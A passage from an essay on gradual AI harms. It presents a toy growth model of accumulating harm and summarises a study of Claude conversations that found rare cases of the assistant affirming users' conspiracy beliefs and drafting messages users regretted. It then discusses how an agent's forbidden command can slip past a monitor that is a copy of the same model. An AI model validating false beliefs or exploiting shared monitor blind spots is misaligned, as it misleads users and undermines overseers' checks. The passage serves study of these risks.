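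This can never exceed 5 units a year. If *g* is 4, the harm levels off at about 28 units. If *g* is 6, it never levels off. Even with *g* at 4, a sudden shock that pushed the harm above about 72 units would start a rise that people could not stop, much as in Kasirzadeh's account. Nobody has measured the corresponding quantities for AI, so we can't tell from the model which case is realistic.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

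Correction also requires someone to notice the harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for one kind of gradual harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from a week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. Claude models classified the conversations, mostly by their potential to have such effects.

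| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of a severely vulnerable user | About 1 in 300 |

In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed they were victims of a conspiracy. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted sending them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues chose for illustration, the 0.076% rate of severe cases would mean 76,000 such cases daily.

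Users did not reliably object. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower where users had acted against their own values, probably because many of these users expressed regret. Users thus marked conversations down when they had noticed harm, but often approved of them otherwise. Training on such ratings could reinforce the harm. In a test with artificial conversations, however, one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, neither encouraged nor discouraged it much.

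In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain the increase, since the share also rose within the riskiest topics. But the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, so the study doesn't establish whether Claude became more harmful.

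The rates also don't show whether small harms build up in a person's life. If the severe cases were spread evenly among users, someone who has five conversations a day would have about a 75% chance of at least one severe case in a year. If the cases were concentrated in a small group, most people would have none and a few would have many. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not distinguish these possibilities. They could also have missed harm that a user never mentioned, and their data cover only one company's product. The study had no comparison group of people who took the same problems to a friend, so it can't show how much harm Claude added.

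The study is even weaker evidence about the loss of human influence over society. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link but did not test it. Teams of people and AI systems might outcompete people working alone while expressing values that the teams' human members do not really hold. The findings make it more plausible that people can welcome a harmful influence, which is one step in the argument, but they don't show that humans are losing control of institutions.

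### When routine failures belong in the analysis of catastrophe

A developer can leave a routine failure out of the analysis if someone repairs it promptly and neither the failure nor its cause weakens the safeguards. A misspelled variable name usually meets these conditions, but a failed backup does not, because it removes a safeguard even if nobody needed the backup that day.

The cause of a small failure can matter more than its immediate harm. Suppose an AI agent issues a forbidden but harmless command and a monitoring model misses it. If a brief network fault interrupted the monitor, the other safeguards may be unaffected. But if the monitor and the agent are copies of one model and both misread the rule, the same misreading could let a destructive command through, and a third copy would probably not catch it.

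Slow harms matter most when each one makes the next harder to notice or reverse. Users who recognise and correct a thousand bad answers may lose only time, but if those answers led them to stop checking, fewer later errors would be corrected, and any argument that the stakes are low depends on that correction. An error rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, so developers would also have to record which safeguards failed together, how long each repair took and whether users noticed the problem themselves.
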